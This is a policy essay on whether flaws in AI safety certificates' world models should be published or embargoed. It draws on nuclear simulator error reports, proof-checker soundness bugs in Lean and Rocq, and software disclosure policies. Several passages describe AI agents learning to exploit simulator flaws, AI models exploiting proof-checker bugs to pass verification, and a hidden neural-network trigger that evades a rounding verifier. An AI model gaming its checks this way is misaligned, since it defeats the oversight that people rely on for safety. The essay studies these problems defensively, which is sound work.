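Nearly everything in these error reports is public. The letters name the program, describe the mistake and give its estimated effect in degrees. Beaver Valley's list refers to descriptions that run to 50 pages. Oconee notified the NRC of its fuel error on 25 November 2014, and the NRC's *Event Notification Report for November 26, 2014* (2014) listed the event the next day. Three Mile Island Alert's *ECCS Computer Codes wrong for Davis Besse and TMI and Oconee* reproduces a public notice that names the two faulty programs and explains the physical cause.

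A company can ask the NRC to withhold confidential commercial information, but it has to mark the passages, justify each request and supply a redacted copy for the public. Usually most of a filing stays public, as in *Supplement to License Amendment Request for Measurement Uncertainty Recapture Power Uprate* (Gillespie, 2012). Duke withheld one enclosure of that application for a power increase and left the rest of the letter public. AREVA's long technical answer about the two 80 °F changes contained nothing proprietary. But the vendor's internal error records stay private, and the filings cite them only by number.

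Separate rules protect security-sensitive information. But none of these companies asked the NRC to keep a simulator error secret because somebody might exploit it.

### Private notice to customers

Companies that sell general-purpose simulation software are less directly involved with the reactor, and they notify customers privately. Another nuclear regulation, 10 CFR Part 21, applies to suppliers of safety-related components, which can include software. If a supplier finds that a product departs from its purchase specification but cannot tell whether this creates a hazard, it must then inform its customers within five working days so that they can find out.

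Ansys is always in this position, because it sells to many industries and doesn't know what each customer simulates. It sorts errors into three classes. A Class 1 error stops the program, and a Class 2 error produces output that is obviously wrong. A Class 3 error lets the program finish with results that "may be wrong but are not easily identifiable as incorrect". The warehouse simulator's missed contacts would be Class 3 errors, because a run in which the fork passes through a gate looks like a run without a collision.

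NRC inspectors visited Ansys in June 2023. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Vendor Inspection Report of Ansys Corporation No. 99902113/2023-201* (2023) describes four Class 3 error reports that reached customers 21 to 65 days after Ansys classified the errors. The company's procedure allowed 60 days. The NRC issued two violations at its lowest severity level, one for the delay and one for a procedure that covered only Class 3 errors instead of every departure from specification. The inspectors also found no criteria for judging whether open-source components were suitable for Ansys products.

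Ansys defended its focus on Class 3 errors in its *Reply to Nuclear Regulatory Commission September 7, 2023, Notice of Violations* (2023). It argued that users can already see Class 1 and Class 2 errors, and that reporting too much could cause users to miss the important notices. It also pointed out that some suspected errors turn out to be users' mistakes, so its staff need time to check them. It promised to report errors within five days of verifying them.

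In *Ansys Corporation Responses to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Inspection Report* (2024), the NRC acknowledged the planned changes and raised no further questions, though it may check them at a later inspection. Bentley Systems, another engineering software vendor, was in the same position. It received a violation notice after an NRC inspection in 2024, having opened five corrective action reports during the inspection and a sixth the week after.

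Ansys has since put the deadline into its contracts. In its *Quality Assurance Services Terms* (2024), the company promises customers who buy the full service agreement, which it designed for the nuclear industry, that it will notify them of any confirmed Class 3 error within five working days. These customers also receive error reports for 40 years after the agreement ends. The long period makes sense because a plant may depend on a calculation long after its owner stops paying for the software. According to Ansys' *Quality Assurance* page, the company posts all Class 3 reports on its customer portal, but only buyers of the full agreement get them by email.

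This arrangement has two weaknesses. The terms set a deadline for reporting a confirmed error but none for confirming it, so a slow investigation can delay the notice without violating them. The notice also goes to the people who run the software, not to those who rely on their results. A nuclear operator must by law report serious errors to the NRC, but a warehouse company that received the same notice might have no duty to tell its insurer or the people who work beside its robots.

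Telling the maintainer may not be enough, so a finder who can identify the certificate holders and the regulators that accepted their certificates should also tell them directly. They can act on much less detail than the maintainer needs. The finder should tell them which certificate is in doubt, how wrong it could be, and what to do until there is a fix.

### Protection before a fix

Re-verification can take months, and the people who rely on a certificate need protection in the meantime. On 23 October 2014, a month before its formal letter about the error, AREVA recommended lower limits on the fuel's heat output. Duke confirmed that the limits already in use at Oconee were at least as strict. Duke received the letter on 25 November and notified the NRC the same day. It filed its full report on 17 December and promised to repeat the worst-case analysis by September 2015.

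For fuel in the middle of its life, the new limit was 2 kilowatts per foot of fuel rod lower than the old one. AREVA estimated that this lowered the peak by 428 °F, which exactly offset the error, so the official figure did not change. Kapopoulos still reported the changes as significant because their absolute values added up to 856 °F. Vendors had used lower limits to compensate for errors before. In a 1995 report published by the NRC, a vendor described reductions of 0.3 to 1.3 kilowatts per foot after it found errors in a program's inputs and in the way data passed between programs.

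Sometimes nobody can work out a safe limit. When Duke found the 225 °F error, it could not estimate how the error affected running Oconee at reduced power with one emergency pump out of service. Culp's table lists the effect as "Unknown", and Duke barred running the plant this way. In December 2014, more than four years after Duke first reported the error, Kapopoulos still listed this mode of operation as not justified.

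The table compares three forms of interim protection, with an equivalent for the warehouse robot.

| Protection | At a reactor | For the warehouse robot | What an outsider could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added margin | AREVA added an extra allowance for fuel temperature to its calculations | Plan safeguards as if the collision rate were many times the certified one | The certificate was too optimistic |
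| Restricted operation | Oconee lowered the heat limit for fuel in mid-life | Cap every robot at 1 m/s | The problem depends on speed |
| Suspended certificate | Duke barred reduced-power running with a pump out of service | Stop the robots | Something is wrong with the certificate |

The more closely a restriction fits the flaw, the less it disrupts operations and the more it reveals about the flaw. Oconee's published limits show that the error was worst for fuel in mid-life. Stopping every robot would reveal almost nothing about the flaw but would halt work in the warehouse.

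The speed cap falls in between. Two robots that meet head-on at 1 m/s each have a closing speed of 2 m/s, the highest at which the simulator catches every contact. An outsider who sees the order learns that speed matters, but the reason could be something ordinary, such as braking distance. Someone who also knows that the fork is 2 cm thick and the simulator moves in steps of 10 milliseconds can divide the thickness by the step, get 2 m/s, and guess that the simulator can miss contacts above that speed. The company could hide the threshold by setting the cap at 0.5 m/s, but journeys would take about twice as long. Software companies under a security embargo face a similar choice, because a published workaround can point to the bug.

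If the robot works near people, the company should accept the hint and impose the cap. Otherwise the robot keeps working at speeds for which its certificate offers little assurance. The company can enforce the cap in the motor controller, so safety does not depend on the agent's cooperation and nobody has to give the agent a reason.

A speed cap in the warehouse doesn't fix the simulator, where the next agent may still be training at 4 m/s. The company also has to stop issuing certificates based on the flawed simulator, or at least recount collisions from the recorded positions before it issues another.

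### An agent can look for the error

Duke's publication of the 428 °F error did not make the fuel at Oconee any hotter, and a reactor cannot seek out conditions that the program gets wrong. Publishing the error therefore caused the companies some embarrassment and perhaps revealed some commercial secrets, but it did not make an accident more likely. An AI agent, by contrast, may learn of a flaw from a published report or find it by trial and error, and then act on it.

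The difference is partly one of degree, because the people who design and run reactors also respond to the simulation. Beaver Valley's owner was planning to raise the power of both units while the calculated peak at Unit 1 was 33 °F below the limit. If a program makes a fuel arrangement seem cooler than it is, designers have a reason to choose it. But they make these choices over years, and the NRC reviews major changes. An agent can try millions of actions in a single training run.

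Nuclear operators estimate the size of an error by calculating its effect on a set of postulated accidents, and the error does not influence which accident happens. Retraining a robot, however, can change how often it enters the region where the world model is flawed. A report on an AI certificate should therefore give both the estimate for the current agent and the worst case for any agent that the certificate might cover. For the warehouse robot, a larger share of fast hours raised the cautious worst case fortyfold.

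Yearly reports would also be too slow for an agent that a company retrains every month. Even 30 days could be long enough for a new version to learn the flaw and pass its tests.

AI regulators could still borrow much of the nuclear system, including a numerical threshold, sums of the absolute values of errors, deadlines that bind suppliers, and interim limits that apply until a full analysis is done. All of these work if the reports go only to the regulator and the relying parties. The nuclear record is much weaker evidence for making the reports public, because nuclear operators never had to consider whether the system being certified could learn from them.

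## The case for publishing every flaw

Nuclear operators publish their simulator errors largely because the law tells them to report them. The argument for doing the same with AI certificates starts from what a certificate is for:

1. A certificate exists to persuade people who did not produce it.
2. Unless they, or someone they trust, can check it, they have only the issuer's word.
3. Checking it takes more than reading the proof or the test results, because the conclusion also rests on the world model, its assumptions and its known errors.
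4. If the maintainer hides a flaw, an outsider can check every line of the proof, find no mistake and still believe something false. The certificate has become a request for trust.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask for much of this. They want the verifier to produce an auditable proof certificate, and they want the world model, or its relevant parts, to be "auditable or monitorable at run time", because its designers' assumptions may hold only some of the time. Ammann argues that a proof is useful only to the extent that parties are willing to act on it, and that those parties need good reason to believe it concerns the system in front of them.

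Neither source requires the audit to be public. A regulator could check a certificate on everyone's behalf, and then only the regulator would need to know the flaws. The argument supports full publication only where the people relying on the certificate are too many or too scattered to tell one by one. This applies much more to a driverless car, whose certificate matters to everyone who crosses the road, than to a robot in a closed warehouse with 40 employees.

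### How proof checkers handle their own errors

The developers of proof checkers have published the errors in their software for many years, and those errors also void certificates. A proof checker is a program that tests whether each step of a formal proof follows from the ones before. Its reliability depends on a small part called the kernel. A "soundness bug" lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Since anything follows from a falsehood, one such bug can make any statement provable, including that a robot never hits anyone.

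Much now depends on these programs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is written as about 17 million lines of code for the checker Lean, more than anyone can read. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the non-profit behind Lean, the Lean Focused Research Organisation (FRO), ran the code through the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day.

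Rocq, an older checker formerly called Coq, keeps a public list of its critical bugs. The copy of this list, *critical-bugs.md*, that came with version 8.20 has about 50 fixed bugs and six unfixed ones. A typical entry lists the faulty component, the versions affected, the finder, any known exploit and the risk. Two of the unfixed bugs can hide an unsafe assumption from Rocq's built-in audit. The developers rate the risk moderate for anyone who skips Rocq's separate checker, coqchk, and nil for anyone who runs it. Publishing the bugs therefore lets users protect themselves before a fix exists. VulnCheck's *Coq and Rocq Prover Print Assumptions Omits Unsafe Universe Checking*, a security advisory about one of the two, repeats the developers' rating.

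Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), dated 22 July, announce the repair of a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a falsehood and reported the bug publicly. Lean's notes on version 4.32.2 (2026), dated the same day, announce the repair.

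The Lean team proposed a fix one hour after receiving the bug report, according to its account, which skybrian excerpts in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The kernel had failed to check certain parameters that disappear when it processes a nested data type. The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker written by another programmer in a different language. Nanoda did check those parameters, but it had an unrelated bug, which its developer had fixed a week before the Lean report. A user with the latest version of nanoda would have caught the false proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the published nanoda report.

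*Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (Brossard, 2026) explains the consequences for certification. The highest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for security products, requires a mathematical proof that a product matches its specification. If Lean had supplied such a proof, nobody could have relied on it until someone rechecked it on a repaired kernel. The advisory quotes Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, who expects more such cases: "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels."

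Within weeks, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more ways to produce a false proof. Lean's notes on version 4.33.1 (2026) describe the causes and the fixes. One bug made the result of a kernel check depend on earlier checks, and an OpenAI agent built two exploits from it. Another also made nanoda accept a false proof. The third could be exploited only on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory, because the attack had to overflow a 32-bit counter. Lean's notes on version 4.34.0 (2026) point out that all three need deliberately constructed input, so they matter to people who check proofs from sources they don't trust.

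In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed a nonsensical proof with Lean's blue tick beside it. The security company had found the underlying error while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review. The error was outside Lean's kernel, in a function that cuts up strings of text.

| Flaw (2026) | What came out, and when | Repair in a release |
|---|---|---|
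| Lean kernel, unchecked parameters | Working exploit on 25 July; cause and short example on 28 July | 28 July |
| Lean kernel and runtime, three routes to a false proof | Causes described in release notes on 21 August | 21 August |
| Lean, text-cutting function | Bogus proof and explanation on 9 September | 14 September, with a test version earlier |
| Rocq, consistency check switched off | Description of the flaw by 24 August | 6 October, in Fedora's packages |

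The Rocq case in the last row shows the risk of publishing early. OSV's *CVE-2026-72714*, an entry in a public vulnerability database, explains how a module can prove a falsehood while Rocq's audit reports nothing unusual, and says that no fix is available. Vasilev (2026) opened a record of the flaw, *CVE-2026-72714 rocq*, for the Linux distribution Fedora on 24 August, and Fedora closed it 43 days later. During those six weeks, the public information warned people not to rely on the audit but also showed them how to cheat it.

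Checkers that handle numbers can fail in ways that are harder to notice. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a company that relied on cvc5, an automated solver that many verification tools use, found a misplaced overflow check in the solver, fixed it and published an account of the bug.

Rounding can cause a similar problem in programs that verify neural networks. Ordinary double-precision arithmetic keeps about 16 significant digits, so adding 1 to 10¹⁷ gives 10¹⁷. Suppose a network contains the sum 10¹⁷ + *x* − 10¹⁷, where *x* is 1 if a hidden trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. A verifier that works from left to right always gets 0 and certifies that the trigger has no effect, but a chip that subtracts first gets *x*, so the trigger works. Once users know that a verifier rounds in this way, they can ask for a new certificate from a verifier that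 tracks the rounding error.

This record shows that publication and quick repair can go together, at least for coding errors in a project with paid staff. A repaired proof checker can recheck an old proof automatically. After a world model is repaired, however, the owner of the warehouse robot would have to simulate 3 million hours again or recount the collisions from stored positions, and correcting a modelling error might first require months of new measurements. The flaw would therefore often be public, with no one yet protected from it, for longer than Lean's few days.

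Proof checkers are also easier to cross-check than warehouse simulators, since few companies have a second, independently built simulator of their warehouse. The Hindustan Times article presents the separate versions of Lean's kernel as reassuring because a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. But in July and August two false proofs got past both the official kernel and nanoda, though a second checker did stop some of the others. Lean FRO plans to make rechecking with independent kernels a routine command for every user by February 2027.

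### Kerckhoffs's principle

People who favour publication often appeal to a rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher must not depend on keeping its design secret. Only the key has to stay secret. The key is short, few people need it, and they can replace it in minutes if it leaks. The design is in every machine and manual, so it will leak sooner or later.

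The point about leaks applies well to world models. Suppose 50 people at the maintainer, the certificate holders and the regulator know about a flaw, and each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking it in any month. The chance that it stays secret for six months is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent.

The point about keys mostly doesn't apply to world models. A cipher's strength comes from a secret key that can be changed if it leaks, whereas the secret in a flawed world model is a weakness, which can't be replaced with a new secret once people learn of it.

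A tester can sometimes add a small secret that works like a key. In the warehouse simulator, the tester could shift all the contact checks by the same random amount, picking a new amount for each simulated hour and hiding it from the agent. The agent could then no longer time a fast fork to pass between two checks. Because the bound of two collisions per million hours assumes random timing, it would hold even for an agent that had read the flaw report.

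This works because someone already understood the flaw, and that person could more simply have shortened the step. Many modelling errors involve nothing that can be randomised. If simulated tyres grip too well because nobody measured them in the wet, a secret number won't correct the simulated braking distance.

Kerckhoffs's principle is therefore good advice about how to build certificates. A certificate should hold even against an agent that knows the world model completely, including its errors, and one that wouldn't needs repair whether or not the flaw is public. The principle gives much less guidance on what to do when someone finds a flaw. A cryptographer who breaks a cipher's design is in the same position as someone who finds a flaw in a simulator, because changing keys fixes neither problem.

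### What else publication achieves

A public notice can reach people a private warning would miss, such as those who run untracked copies of an open-source simulator or rely on its results without running it.

Publishing flaws also lets people count them. Rocq's list covers versions 8.0 (2004) to 8.20 (2024) and contains about 55 bugs, or nearly three a year. For three of the older bugs, it gives exact dates for the mistake and the first repair, and the gaps are two years and four months, five years and four months, and seven years and eight months. An insurer could use such figures to estimate how many undiscovered flaws a mature proof checker still has. The figures include only the bugs people found, so the true rate is higher, but no comparable public list exists for the simulators behind most AI certificates, so insurers lack even this partial evidence for them.

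Another claim is that maintainers can't put off fixing a flaw once everyone knows about it, but the evidence is mixed. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after a public report, when the false Collatz proof was already attracting attention. But one of the six unfixed bugs on Rocq's public list has been there since version 8.1, because triggering it takes something like an extremely large number of arguments and the developers evidently had higher priorities. Publication lets outsiders see the delay and judge whether the reason is good, but it doesn't provide programmers to fix the flaw.

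The strongest benefit may be that openness brings in outsiders to look for flaws. In at least five of the older Rocq entries, the person who found the bug also fixed it, which suggests that insiders did much of the searching. In 2026, outsiders using AI models found Lean's bugs. But they could do so because Lean's source code is public, which doesn't require publishing each flaw as soon as it is found. A maintainer could open its simulator to everyone and still ask anyone who finds a flaw to wait a few weeks before publishing it.

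### Trade secrets and false alarms

Companies can report a simulator's flaws without publishing the simulator, which answers their objection that a good one is a valuable trade secret. Waymo's simulator, for example, draws on years of driving that competitors can't repeat. A report that reads "Versions 3.1 to 3.6 miss contacts above 2 m/s when the step is 10 milliseconds" reveals very little about the simulator but gives a relying party nearly everything it needs. Nuclear companies have used redacted filings for decades.

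This reply is weaker for learned simulators. A useful report on a flaw in one might have to include the recorded scenes in which the simulator goes wrong. Those scenes may be confidential or show the faces of people who never agreed to appear in the report. Without them, nobody outside the company can reproduce the flaw, and readers must again take the company's word for how serious it is.

False alarms are the more practical worry, one that Ansys raised with the NRC. AI tools now let anyone produce hundreds of plausible bug reports. If each report made a cautious operator stop its robots, operators would soon learn to ignore such reports.

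Maintainers of proof checkers deal with this by asking for an example they can run. Gopinathan's report included a few lines of code that made Lean prove a falsehood, and Brossard supplied a package that anyone could run to see Lean prove that 0 = 1. A maintainer can confirm or reject such a report in minutes. Whoever found the warehouse flaw could make a report that is just as easy to check by specifying a fork, a panel and a range of speeds. This is only a partial solution for modelling errors, because running an example can't show that simulated pedestrians are too careful. Someone would have to compare that claim with street recordings before relying parties acted on it.

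A report can describe a flaw correctly and still give bad advice. On 2 August Brossard told readers that no stable version of Lean contained the fix and directed them to an experimental build, although Lean's repaired release is dated 28 July. Such mistakes are less likely when the maintainer reads a notice before it is published, but Brossard complained that Lean had no security policy and no private channel for reports.

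Some people who work on these tools want flaws published more formally. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a formal-methods researcher and a Lean programmer call for every soundness bug to get an entry in the public vulnerability catalogue. They have bet $256 on whether, within a year, a flawed AI-generated proof will survive at least 48 hours of discussion by experienced Lean users. The researcher expects it to, because training rewards models for getting past the checker by any means. The programmer expects open scrutiny to expose the flaw sooner. Experts can export a suspicious proof as inert data and examine it in many ways, and the false Collatz proof failed as soon as anyone wrote its malformed data type as ordinary source code.

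### Letting a few auditors see everything

One compromise is to give a small group of auditors the whole world model and its list of flaws, and to publish only their verdict. This keeps the details away from competitors and out of later agents' training data.

Limiting review to a few auditors makes it more likely that a flaw will be missed. If each reviewer has a 10 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw, independently of the others, five auditors will all miss it 59 per cent of the time, while 50 reviewers will all miss it only 0.5 per cent of the time. Real reviewers are less independent, since they read the same manuals and try the same tests. The Rocq bug that lasted more than seven years was in code that anyone could read, so allowing many people to look doesn't guarantee that anyone will.

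AI changes this calculation somewhat in the auditors' favour. OpenAI's internal models found three holes in a kernel that experts had studied for years. Five auditors with models of that strength and full access to the simulator might find more flaws than a large public that has neither. If so, the case for publishing everything has to rest mainly on who gets to know about the flaws afterwards, rather than on finding them.

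That is where restricted audit is weakest. The auditors need to be independent of the company, but the company usually pays them. They also need the right to tell relying parties when a certificate has failed, without asking the company first. Without that right, an audit would do little more than add a respected name to the company's request for trust. If the auditors had it, the warehouse's staff and insurer could learn, without seeing the simulator, that the certificate no longer holds above 2 m/s.

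### Proofs that hide the world model

Cryptography offers a way to check a certificate without seeing the world model. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Ammann names the technique as one way to let outsiders check certificates without access to sensitive information, but notes that it needs more work at this scale.

For a safety certificate, the company could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its world model and another of its agent. It would then produce a zero-knowledge proof that the agent with one fingerprint meets the published safety specification in the world model with the other. Anyone could check the proof, and an operator could compare the agent's fingerprint with the software in its own robots. This deals with Ammann's worry that a proof might belong to some other system.

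A zero-knowledge proof doesn't deal with flaws in the simulator. The warehouse simulator with its 10-millisecond step would yield a valid proof, because the robot avoids every collision that the simulator can detect. The company could also prove that its hidden model predicts a public set of real recordings to within a stated error. This would expose gross mistakes, but it would reveal little about the model's errors in rare situations that the recordings don't contain, and an agent in training drifts towards those situations. The cryptography can also be wrong. TBTL found the cvc5 bug while testing a tool that verifies zero-knowledge programs, and warned that the error could invalidate such verification.

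Publishing flaws makes zero-knowledge proofs more useful, because people can't ask for the right proof until they know which settings matter. Once a report on the contact flaw has shown that step length matters, an insurer could demand a proof that the company's hidden simulator uses steps of 5 milliseconds or less, and the company could give one without revealing any other setting.

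## The case for a temporary embargo

Coordinated disclosure delays publishing a flaw to allow time to correct it. An insurer that wants to know which simulator settings matter can often wait a few weeks for the answer, provided someone uses those weeks to correct the simulator.

### How the procedure works

In software security, someone who finds a flaw first sends the maintainer a private report with enough detail to reproduce it. The maintainer acknowledges the report, then writes and tests a fix. The two agree on a publication date, unless the finder has already set a deadline. On that date the finder publishes the details, ideally after users have had time to install the fix.

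Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* is a current example, covering flaws that the company's Claude models find in other people's software. A human researcher generally confirms each finding before Anthropic sends it with any suggested patch. If the maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic aims to take the flaw to an outside coordinator. For flaws reported from January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish serious ones after 30 days and others after 45. A maintainer who is making progress can get 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is seven days. Once a patch exists, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details, so that users can install it.

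Coordinated disclosure originally had no deadlines. The vendor chose when a flaw was published, on the theory that publishing before a fix only helps attackers. Google's researchers worked this way for over a decade before the company set up Project Zero, a team that hunts for flaws in widely used software. According to Google Project Zero (2019), many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A vendor who thinks only the finder knows about a flaw has little reason to hurry. But Google (2015) warned that when its team found a flaw in an important target, skilled attackers often already knew about it.

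Project Zero gave vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. By July 2025 it had applied this deadline to 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch. One vendor's response time improved by 40 per cent over seven years. These are the team's own figures, and without a control group, some of the improvement may have come from better patching across the industry. Still, vendors evidently could meet the deadline, though few had set one like it themselves.

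### How Project Zero changed its deadline

From 2021, Google Project Zero followed a policy it called "90+30". A vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and the team published the details of the flaw 30 days after the patch came out. If there was no patch by day 90, the team published then, although a vendor who was nearly finished could ask for 14 more days.

In July 2025 Project Zero added a trial policy called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publicly names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but gives no technical details. Willis, who announced the trial, wanted to shorten the "upstream patch gap", the time between one company's fix and its arrival in products from other companies that use the same code. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), the security writer Bruce Schneier said he had "mixed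 feelings" about the idea.

World models have the same gap, because companies often run private copies of open-source simulators. With early notice, they would at least know to watch for a fix.

Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, the trial's public list, covered 57 closed reports from 2026 as of 3 November. Vendors had closed 19 of them within 30 days and all but three within 90. For 46 of the 57, the list gives "Unknown" as the date when the fix first protected a user's device, so even a team that tracks this closely often can't tell when a fix reaches users.

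Ten days later the team replaced 90+30 with a policy it calls "Full X", under which it publishes every flaw X days after reporting it, fixed or not. X is now 90. According to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026), it will drop to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. The table shows how many days after the report details come out under each rule.

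| Vendor's fix | 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 47 | Day 77 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 83 | Day 113 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| None by day 104 | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |

For now, the change delays publication for vendors who fix a flaw quickly, unless they ask for an earlier date. The 30-day rule will be much harsher. If a vendor needs 83 days to fix a flaw, the flaw will be public and unfixed for 53 of them. Two-thirds of the closed reports on the team's list took longer than 30 days.

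Project Zero gives three reasons, all related to large language models. The models help attackers find the same flaws during an embargo. They also help attackers turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, so withholding the details for another month hides little. Finally, the team now finds several flaws a week in targets where it used to find a few a year, so it can no longer negotiate over each one.

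Project Zero won't set disclosure deadlines by severity. It argues, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, that severity affects how much harm a flaw does but not how likely attackers are to find it. Anthropic does set a shorter deadline for serious flaws. For a world model, both severity and the chance of discovery matter, and they tend to rise together, because an agent is likely to find a flaw during training if it saves the agent a lot of time or effort.

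### Who is the vendor, and who is the attacker?

Most of the roles in software disclosure have a counterpart when the flaw is in a world model.

| Software security | World model |
|---|---|
| Vendor | The maintainer of the simulator |
| User who installs the patch | A certificate holder who has to repeat the tests, and the relying parties behind it |
| Attacker | An agent in training, or a developer looking for an easy test |
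| Exploit | Behaviour that passes the check but is dangerous in reality |
| Patch | A corrected world model, followed by re-verification |

The comparison starts to fail in the last row. Installing a software patch removes the flaw from the user's machine, but correcting the warehouse simulator does not change the certificates it has already produced, and the robots they cover keep working at the same speeds.

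Re-verifying a system can take longer than fixing the simulator. Suppose the warehouse company has 100 computers, each of which can simulate 50 hours of work in an hour. Repeating the 3 million simulated hours behind its certificate would take 600 hours, or 25 days. Cutting the simulator's time step from 10 to 5 milliseconds roughly doubles the computation, so the repeat would take about 50 days. If the maintainer delivers its fix on day 20, the company finishes around day 70. The finder would have published on day 50 under 90+30, or on day 30 under a 30-day rule.

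The embargo need not last 70 days. A recount from stored positions would be much quicker, and a speed cap protects people within a day. Help Net Security reports that software vendors have also begun trying alternatives to patches, such as temporarily switching off the faulty code. For a world model, the finder could reasonably treat a certificate as dealt with once its holder has re-verified it, suspended it or restricted the system enough to make the flaw irrelevant. A 30-day deadline is then realistic for many coding errors.

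Modelling errors are harder to correct within any fixed period, because doing so may require new measurements. The closest precedent in software security is the handling of hardware flaws. Project Zero allowed 216 days for Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws, and still accepts that such cases may need extra time. Anthropic also plans to agree on separate timelines for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

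The other difficulty is that the attacker may be the product under test. A software embargo works by keeping the flaw secret from attackers. With a world model, the company that trains the agent has to be told, because it must stop training in the flawed simulator. Its AI coding tools may then read the report while helping with the fix, and those tools may share a base model with the agent. The people who agree on the embargo therefore have to decide which AI systems, as well as which employees, may see the report.

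By default, Project Zero declines to share its reports with other organisations that a flaw affects, because it has seen such sharing cause leaks and slow down patches. If finders of world-model flaws followed this rule strictly, certificate holders would be left relying on results that the finders know to be wrong. But a finder can warn them without revealing how the flaw works.

### How embargoes fared in 2026

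In early May 2026 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, listed a flaw in the Linux kernel as actively exploited. The flaw let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly briefing from the group disclose.io, reports that federal agencies had until 15 May to patch it. Linux is a difficult case for any embargo because hundreds of products include the kernel, and each distributor has to ship the fix separately. Open-source simulators have fewer users, but they are also included in other products whose distributors must each ship the fix.

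In October, word leaked that PHP, the programming language behind most websites, was preparing emergency fixes for two critical flaws. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), many people feared that attackers with AI would find the flaws before the fixes arrived, and the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. Attackers did not cause the damage that people feared in the first days. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* links to a later assessment in which some experts call the threat overblown.

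The leak shows that a rumour can direct attackers towards a flaw even without technical details. Attackers who hear that PHP has a critical flaw still have a very large codebase to search, while those who hear that the warehouse simulator has a flaw above 2 m/s can find almost the exact line of code. An early public notice about a world model should therefore be vaguer than the private warning to certificate holders.

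Some projects avoid embargoes. They fix a security flaw in the open, without labelling it as one, and trust that attackers won't notice it among thousands of routine changes. Linux developers have long tended to do this. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, went further for flaws found with AI. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that he treats any such bug as public by definition, presumably because other people with the same tools will find it too. He also asks people who report AI findings to check them and help with the fix.

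Fixing a flaw in public is fast and avoids the risk that people told about it in secret will leak it. But Project Zero regards a public source-code patch as roughly equivalent to publishing the flaw, because attackers study patches to find the flaws, and AI now does much of that work for them.

If a flaw in a world model makes an agent look safer than it is, fixing it without saying so would be worse than either an embargo or full publication. Suppose the maintainer shortens the simulator's time step and describes the change as "improved contact handling". New certificates would be sound, but holders of old ones would have no reason to recheck them, and anyone who compared the two versions could work out what the old version missed.

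The broader complaint in 2026 was that 90 days had become too long. ITPro quotes Anthropic as explaining that the older policies assumed people would write the fixes and nobody else was likely to find the same bug. Anthropic says neither assumption still holds. Schneier (2026), *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*, reproduces an abstract in which the cybersecurity expert Melissa Hathaway argues that disclosure has to become a coordinated national and international effort, with much more investment in automated repair.

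Flaws are being found much faster than they are being fixed. By 2 November 2026 Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them, or about 12 per cent. This suggests that shortening a deadline won't produce a matching increase in fixes. The figure isn't comparable with Project Zero's 95 per cent, because many of the reports were recent and more than half were sent without being checked by an outside firm.

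### How often someone else finds the same flaw

An embargo is worth little if others are likely to find the flaw before it ends. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happens in software.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied a private collection of more than 200 exploits for flaws unknown to the vendors. After a year, outsiders had found and made public about 5.7 per cent of the flaws.

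In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris used public records of more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and the Android phone system, and counted those that two or more people had reported independently. They estimated that 15 to 20 per cent of the flaws were found again within a year. For Android alone, the figure was about 14 per cent within 60 days.

If flaws were rediscovered at a steady rate, these yearly figures would imply a 1 to 5 per cent chance of rediscovery during a 90-day embargo. The Android result suggests that the real risk can be higher, because discoveries cluster. A new tool or a fashionable target leads several people to examine the same code in the same month. Both studies also miss the worst case, in which an attacker finds the flaw and tells nobody.

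Rediscovery rates have probably risen since 2017. Google's *Expanding Transparency* reports that the company's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for flaws, now receives 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. If people draw their reports from a fixed pool of flaws, the number of matching pairs grows with the square of the number of reports, so about four times as many reports would produce 15 times as many duplicates. Each flaw would be about four times as likely to be rediscovered, not 15 times. That increase would raise the 2017 estimates of the 90-day risk to between 6 and 20 per cent.

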